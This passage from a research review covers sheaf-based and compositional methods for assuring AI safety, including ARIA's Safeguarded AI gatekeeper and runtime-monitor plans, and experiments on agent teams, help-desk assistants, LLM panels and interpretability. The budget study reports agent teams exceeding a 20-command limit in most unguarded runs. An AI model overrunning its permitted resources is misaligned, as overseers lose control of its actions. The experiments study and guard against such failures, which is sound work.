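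Lee and colleagues explain why this works less well for AI. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. Evaluators often lack a correct answer to compare with, so they argue that the system is no worse than an existing one. A company that builds on another company's model may also find that the model has changed without notice.

A sheaf model would not fix these problems, because it takes the data on each part as given. But it could improve the step from the smaller claims to the main one. Whoever writes a safety case would have to list the variables that each claim covers, identify where the claims overlap and name the requirement that each interaction must meet. The missing budget limit would then be easier to notice, though an ordinary review of the interfaces could also find it.

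Much of the evidence about AI is also statistical, whereas the conditions above assume that each assurance always holds. For statistical assurances, a simple bound can be used instead. If ten assurances each fail in at most 1% of runs, then at most 10% of runs contain any failure, whether or not the failures are independent. If the ten together imply safety, the system is safe in at least 90% of runs. The bound applies only if the 1% figures hold in the assembled system, where each component's inputs come from the other components rather than a test set.

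### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt in these sources to build such tools for AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI can work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped selecting a team for the programme's machine-learning part and would widen its work on tools for mathematical assurance.

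Programme director Nora Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, set out in *Safeguarded AI*, moves £18 million from machine learning to these tools because AI had advanced faster than expected. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the plan focuses instead on making society more resilient. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified software and models, starting with cybersecurity.

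Compositional models remain central to the plan. Ammann wants a common mathematical language for describing software, physical processes and neural networks, with rules for combining the descriptions and a library of results about when properties of the parts carry over to the whole. The plan relies on category theory and diagrams for this, rather than on sheaves or cohomology specifically.

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists David Jaz Myers's project on the theory of systems and Matteo Capucci's on specification languages as active, and a project on composable systems led by Master and Zans Mihejevs as closed. In research of this kind, the way components are connected is itself a mathematical object. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025), for example, treats patterns of connection as operations on systems and includes maps between systems with different interfaces.

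Ammann expects that as AI writes more of the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. The programme therefore also funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and runtime monitors that check whether a system still fits its model.

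## What experiments on AI agents and models have found

Researchers have begun to look for these failures in real language models. Heng ran ten studies. Five used AI agents or public data, and the other five reanalysed published runs or confirmed by computer that a mechanism works as proved. The main agent experiments all used one model, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, and Heng fixed each design before scoring any runs.

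### One hidden fact

The first study tests the theorem on missing information. An agent reads a log of 60 events in which three teams commit, revert and re-apply changes to a shared parameter, and must name the current version. Heng made two copies of each of 40 logs, one complete and one without its last event. The missing event could be any of three, each of which would make a different version current, so an agent with the incomplete log can only guess and should be right about one time in three.

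| What the agent could use | Complete log | Last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 40 of 40 each | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| A majority vote over five samples | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
| A search tool that cannot show the event | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| A search tool that can show any event | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| One sentence stating the current version | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

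None of the methods that left the event hidden did significantly better than chance. The agent's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45, close to the one-in-three chance of guessing correctly among three options.

The theorem already implies these scores, but it does not predict how a model will guess. Heng repeated the test with 80 new logs on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Both models solved all 80 tasks when given a sentence stating the current version. Without that sentence, Opus solved 13 to 21, depending on the method, and Haiku solved 0 to 6. Random guessing would solve about 27. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku named the version from before the hidden event.

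### A budget of 20 calls

The TeamBench benchmark gives a planner, an executor and a verifier different permissions. In one of its tasks, the whole team may run 20 commands. Heng ran this task five times under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Runs over budget | Commands used |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Team that can see the live count | 4 of 5 | median 29 |
| Program that refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | exactly 20 |
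| Quotas of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 | at most 20 |

The two zeros were guaranteed because the program refuses the 21st command. The second row is the informative result, since it shows that agents given the total used far fewer commands but still usually exceeded the limit.

Quotas, the simpler remedy, did at least as well as the central program. Teams with quotas fully passed four runs out of five, while teams with the central program fully passed two out of five. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the central program runs also required a valid sign-off from the verifier.

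An earlier version of the experiment failed because its budget guard tracked the wrong data. The guard correctly counted entries in a ledger inside the task, but the teams were issuing between 22 and 67 shell commands, so it made no difference over 27 runs.

### Changes that nobody rereads

In another study, Heng used τ²-bench Telecom, a simulated help desk where an assistant controls the phone company's records and a simulated customer controls the phone. Heng introduced three kinds of problems: a rule or permission changes and makes a previously valid action invalid, a figure changes after the assistant has read it, or something silently undoes a change the assistant has made.

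One group of runs had no guard. Another had ordinary checks, which test each action against the current rules. The last group had those checks plus a memory of what the assistant had read and what it had changed.

| Trouble introduced | No guard | Ordinary checks | Checks with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action stops being valid | 14 of 34 runs went wrong | 0 of 35 | 0 of 34 |
| A figure changes after reading | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
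| A completed change disappears | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

In the last row, the benchmark's own grader gave average scores of 0.00, 0.07 and 1.00. In the row above, it gave the ordinary checks full marks even though every run had acted on an outdated figure, so the benchmark does not detect this failure.

The parts that don't fit together here are the moment the assistant reads a figure and the moment it acts on it. Databases have long handled this by recording the version of everything a transaction reads and rechecking those versions before saving. Heng notes that any software that continuously monitored the completed changes would have matched the results in the last row.

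### Collisions in public data

In the studies so far, researchers created the failures they measured. To find out how often such failures occur naturally, Heng examined public data from an annual contest for programs that match ontologies, which are formal vocabularies of concepts. The contest uses seven ontologies about academic conferences, and for each pair, a program lists which concepts mean the same thing.

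Each list can look one-to-one while the network as a whole merges concepts that should stay separate. Following links from a concept in one ontology to a second ontology, then to a third, and back to the first can lead to a different concept. In 2025, five programs produced links that merged "Author" with "Author of paper" in a single ontology this way. Translations around a loop fail in the same way in the beam example.

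Between 2018 and 2024, 23 of 45 networks of ontologies (51%, 95% interval 37% to 65%) contained a collision that could not be found by checking any single pair. In 2025, five of seven networks contained one, and checking loops of three ontologies would have found 78% of that year's collisions.

A collision is a warning rather than a logical contradiction, because two differently named concepts in one ontology could still be equivalent. Collisions do tend to indicate mistakes. In 2025, the experts' reference answers lacked 41.7% of the links on colliding chains, compared with 27.0% of other links. The reference is incomplete, so an absent link is not always wrong.

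A program can find these collisions without sheaf theory by grouping all linked concepts together and looking for groups that contain two concepts from the same ontology.

### Agents who each see one pair

Heng then gave the same kind of problem to agents, using 40 tasks built from real collisions and 20 tasks without collisions. In one arrangement, a single agent saw all the candidate links and knew the rules. In the others, a separate agent handled each pair of ontologies, and a program merged their answers. F1 measures accuracy by combining the share of chosen links that are correct with the share of correct links the agents chose.

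| Arrangement | Tasks with a hidden collision left | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sees everything | 0 of 40 | 0.803 |
| Split views, no check | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| Split views, check of each pair | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| Split views, check of the whole network | 0 of 40 | 0.774 |

The check of the whole network found every collision and raised no false alarms on the 20 clean tasks, but the repairs reduced accuracy. The check didn't identify the smallest repair. It sent each faulty chain to every agent with a link in it, and each agent deleted its own link. The agents removed 47 links to fix nine collisions, though one well-chosen deletion per collision would have been enough. If the drop in accuracy came only from the nine repaired tasks, their F1 fell by about 0.1 on average.

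The check is useful when no single agent can take in the whole network. An agent that could see everything didn't need it, and resolved all 40 collisions unaided. That agent also did better than a standard automatic repair method on 26 tasks and worse on 10.

### Where ordinary tools did as well

Heng predicted that the general approach would only match existing tools wherever those tools already track the relevant facts, and several results support this. Quotas protected the budget, and ordinary checks stopped the actions that had become invalid. In a simulated pipeline, a source was reissued before the results based on it were saved. Heng's software and a tool that tracked dependencies both avoided all eight unsafe saves.

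The most detailed tie between Heng's software and a classical method comes from the design of a supersonic business jet, where the calculations for structure, aerodynamics and propulsion depend on one another in a loop. Stopping after one or three passes through the loop didn't give a consistent design in any of the 86 cases. Gauss–Seidel iteration, the classical method, repeats the calculations until the results stop changing. It and Heng's software both succeeded in all 86 cases, with exactly the same amount of work.

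None of these studies shows that a sheaf calculation finds something other methods miss. Heng describes the sheaf language as a way of interpreting and organising the results. The experiments use only concrete checks such as counters, version numbers and loops of links.

The evidence also has ordinary limits. Heng is the sole author and works at a company, Tote AI. The budget result comes from five runs per arrangement of one task, and the budget, help-desk and split-view studies each use a single model. Only the ontology contest measures how often a failure occurs without anyone setting it up.

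### Fifty agents around a clock

Hirota, Kanna and colleagues (2026), in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, produced a panel in which neighbouring agents nearly agree but the panel as a whole does not agree at all. Fifty agents sit on a ring, and each estimates the time of day at which some event peaks. Their starting estimates are spread evenly around the clock, in order around the ring, so neighbours begin about half an hour apart. In every round, each agent sees the latest estimates of its five or seven nearest neighbours on either side and is told to give equal weight to its own estimate and to theirs. Most trials last 30 rounds.

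The study includes 228 clock trials with 14 combinations of model and reasoning effort. The main results concern gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. At low and medium effort, all 20 trials ended with neighbours' estimates close together, but the estimates as a whole still ran once around the clock. At minimal effort, the estimates moved more erratically.

The pattern persists because each agent is already at the average of its neighbours' times. With six agents at 00:00, 04:00, 08:00, 12:00, 16:00 and 20:00, for example, the agent at 08:00 sees 04:00 and 12:00, which average 08:00, so it stays where it is. Higher effort made the agents follow the averaging instruction more closely, and so preserved the pattern. An agent that followed the instruction exactly would move halfway towards its neighbours' average. Hirota and colleagues estimated that the agents moved 47% to 49% of the way at low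 and medium effort, but only 22% at minimal effort.

To measure the pattern, they calculate a *winding number*. Go around the ring once, take the shorter way round the clock from each agent's estimate to the next, and count forward steps as positive:

k = (sum of the steps) / 24 hours.

For the six agents, each step is +4 hours, so the steps add up to 24 hours and k = 24/24 = 1. In all 20 trials at low and medium effort, k was 1 in every round from the 20th on.

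The winding number is an obstruction class. When clocks showed ordinary numbers, the differences between their readings always added up to zero around a loop. On a 24-hour dial, the differences need only add up to a whole number of days, k. If k is not zero, no readings on an ordinary number line can produce all these differences, just as no readings could meet the demands (3, 4, 8).

The agents could still agree, for example if all fifty answered noon, but they cannot get there by small adjustments. Moving the estimates slightly changes each step slightly, but the total must remain a whole number of days, so k stays the same until some pair of neighbours is 12 hours apart. Agents can also disagree when k = 0, as they do when their estimates run from 06:00 to 18:00 and back through the same hours.

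Hirota and colleagues use terms from the physics of coupled oscillators, not sheaves, and they find k by adding up the steps. A single measure of agreement across the panel would also have revealed the problem, because it was about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The only extra information from the winding number is that the disagreement is orderly. Judging consensus by how uniform the local agreement is, however, is misleading. Of the 90 clock trials that looked settled by that test, 36 had estimates spread around the clock.

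The pattern disappeared when Hirota and colleagues rewired the ring at random, keeping each agent's number of peers the same. All 25 trials, across three models, ended in agreement. The Laplacian gives reason to expect fast agreement on such networks. Across seven networks, local agreement tended to take longer to become uniform when the Laplacian's smallest positive eigenvalue was smaller, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

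Part of the result comes from the starting estimates, which already wound once around the clock. Hirota and colleagues ran only two medium-effort trials with shuffled estimates. Both still ended with a winding, in opposite directions, but two trials are too few to show how often a winding forms by itself. The task also has no correct answer, and the agents exchange times without giving reasons.

*Local verification cannot detect non-transportability* (2026) applies cohomology directly to what agents know. It proposes that an agent decline to answer when the cohomology class of its evidence from different contexts differs from zero by more than some tolerance. Missing evidence can hide a nonzero class but not create one, much as deleting a comparison opens a loop. The reported tests are simulations, and the paper acknowledges the limits of testing on one's own model.

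### Whether explanations of a model fit together

The same question arises inside a single model. Interpretability researchers usually explain what a model does on certain inputs or in certain circuits, and hope that these partial explanations combine into an explanation of the whole model. Wang (2026), in *Separation and Gluing of Explanations on Sites of Dynamical Systems*, studies when they do, with proofs but no experiments. The paper treats a model as a machine with states, inputs and outputs, and an explanation as a simpler machine that predicts the outputs in terms people understand.

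If two explanations of the whole machine make the same predictions on every region, they make the same predictions everywhere, because every starting state lies in some region. But local explanations that agree where they overlap may not combine into an explanation of the whole machine, as Wang shows with a four-state counterexample.

| State | Input a | Input b |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | outputs 0, stays | outputs 0, moves to s₂ |
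| s₁ | outputs 1, stays | outputs 1, stays |
| s₂ | outputs 1, moves to s₁ | outputs 1, moves to s₁ |
| s₃ | outputs 1, stays | outputs 1, moves to s₂ |

The explanations are not allowed to distinguish input a from input b. One explanation covers s₀, s₁ and s₂, and predicts 0 forever from s₀ and 1 forever from the other two. Another covers s₁, s₂ and s₃, and predicts 1 forever from all three. They agree about s₁ and s₂. But input b leads to s₂ from both s₀ and s₃, so a combined explanation would have to predict 0s after s₂ when the starting state was s₀ and 1s when it was s₃.

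Running the machine for two steps exposes the fault in the first explanation much more simply than comparing it with another explanation. Starting from s₀, the inputs b and then a give the outputs 0 and 1, but the first explanation predicts 0 and 0. It counts as valid only because the definition checks one step at a time and lets s₂ correspond to one thing as a starting state and another as a state the machine has just reached.

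Wang also gives a condition for combining local explanations that are fixed rules from a concept to an output. Under some continuity assumptions, these rules always combine if and only if no concept covers clearly separate clusters of inputs. Suppose a classifier gives photographs of dogs a score of 0.9 and drawings of dogs a score of 0.4. The rule "dogs score 0.9" is right for the photographs, and "dogs score 0.4" is right for the drawings. These rules never conflict on an overlap because no input is in both groups, but no single score is right for all the dog pictures. Comparing the pictures' scores would show this directly.

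The most practical result, which follows from Helly's theorem, is that approximate explanations can be compatible in pairs but not all together. Suppose three inputs fall under one concept and the model's outputs for them are the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2. A single prediction can be within 1.1 of any two corners, because the midpoint of a side is 1 away from both its ends. But every point is at least 1.15 from some corner, so no prediction is within 1.1 of all three. Auditors who compare explanations only in pairs would miss this. They may have to check k explanations together if the classifier outputs probabilities for k classes, but pairs are enough if it outputs only a class label.

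These proofs use geometry and direct argument. Wang acknowledges that the sheaf framework supplied the questions but not the methods of proof. The paper also calculates no cohomology. Wang expects that H¹ would be zero for a suitable linear version of the four-state example and so would not detect the failure.

### Paraphrases inside a transformer

In *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, Grant and Wang (2026) do calculate with a sheaf on real models. (Peng Wang is not the author of the previous paper.) A language model produces different activations, the lists of numbers that represent text internally, for two paraphrases of the same fact. Grant and Wang make each sentence a vertex, join paraphrases by an edge, and use the sheaf Laplacian to find the directions in which the activations of paraphrases differ least and most.

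The directions in which activations differ least between wordings of a fact encode the fact itself. Grant and Wang tested on eight models whether the activations for new wordings could be matched to the right fact among similar ones, such as the capitals of different countries. Using just 20 of these directions gave 81.6% accuracy on average, against 64.5% for the full activations, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. LEACE, a method for erasing a concept from activations, removes only one direction here and scores the same as the untouched activations, so the 17.1-point gain the paper reports over LEACE is the same as the gain over the full activations.

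Grant and Wang prove that in this setting their Laplacian is the covariance matrix of the differences between paraphrases, within the compressed space they use. A statistician could therefore find the same directions without sheaves. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that also uses labels for the facts, scored slightly higher, at 83.7%. Isolated pairs form no loops, so H¹ is zero, and the paper uses "H¹ directions" only as a mnemonic for the directions in which paraphrases differ most. *PAGR* (2026), which uses a sheaf to help language models retrieve evidence, likewise measures consistency by H⁰ and warns against using H¹.

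The directions that differ most have a strong influence on the output. Removing 20 of them from Mistral-7B cut its recall of facts from 46.7% to 0%, while removing 20 random directions of matching variability left it at 47.0%.

Loops enter when Grant and Wang stack the layers of a model. Each pair of paraphrases at two successive layers forms a square. Let d be the difference between the paraphrases at the first layer and d′ the difference at the second. Let R be a rotation fitted to carry the first layer's coordinates to the second's. The values on the two upright edges are what R fails to predict for each sentence, and they differ by d′ − Rd. Around the square, the values add up to

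d + (d′ − Rd) − d′ = d − Rd.

The *harmonic mass* is the share of the squared edge values that no values on the vertices can account for. Grant and Wang compare it with how many facts a model still gets right after they push its activations in a random direction.

| Model | Harmonic mass, 2 layers | Harmonic mass, 4 layers | Facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 39.4% |
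| Llama-3-8B | 0.001 | 0.002 | 36.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.018 | 34.3% |
| Phi-2 | 0.033 | 0.126 | 27.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.036 | 0.107 | 9.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.079 | 0.071 | 4.2% |

With two layers, models with higher mass tend to be more fragile, and the rank correlation is 0.90. With four layers, the three robust models still have the lowest values, but the three fragile ones are in reverse order and the correlation falls to 0.77. Grant and Wang acknowledge that six models are too few to establish a predictor.

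It is also unclear what the mass measures. The paper interprets it as a sign that passing to the next layer and passing to a paraphrase do not commute. But d′ cancels, so the sum is d − Rd. If the second layer's coordinates were those of the first with one axis reversed, the sum would usually be nonzero even for a model that carried both paraphrases forward in exactly the same way. Rotating d into the second layer's coordinates before adding would make every sum zero. The mass may still be a useful warning of fragility, but one can calculate d − Rd directly, and the paper does not compare the mass with a simpler predictor.

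Other tests in the paper found no benefit from loops. Linking all the paraphrases of a fact, rather than separate pairs, improved retrieval by 6.5 points. But an open chain with as many links as a ring did almost as well, and the 0.5-point difference between them was not significant for any of the eight models. In four models, the mismatch around loops of related facts was no larger than expected by chance, as estimated by shuffling which paraphrase belonged to which fact. When Grant and Wang trained a small add-on to GPT-2 to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, it did slightly better without the terms for loops and transitions between layers.

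Steering, which means pushing a model's activations to change its style, gave mixed results. On Llama-2-7B, the best sheaf-based direction preserved 31.0% of facts, compared with 21.1% for a rival method and 4.2% for a random direction. On Mistral-7B, the best one did no better than random, within statistical error, and on Llama-3-8B the sheaf-based directions did worse, preserving 26.1% against 36.0%. The best restriction map differed between models, so anyone using the method on a new model would have to choose a map without knowing which works.
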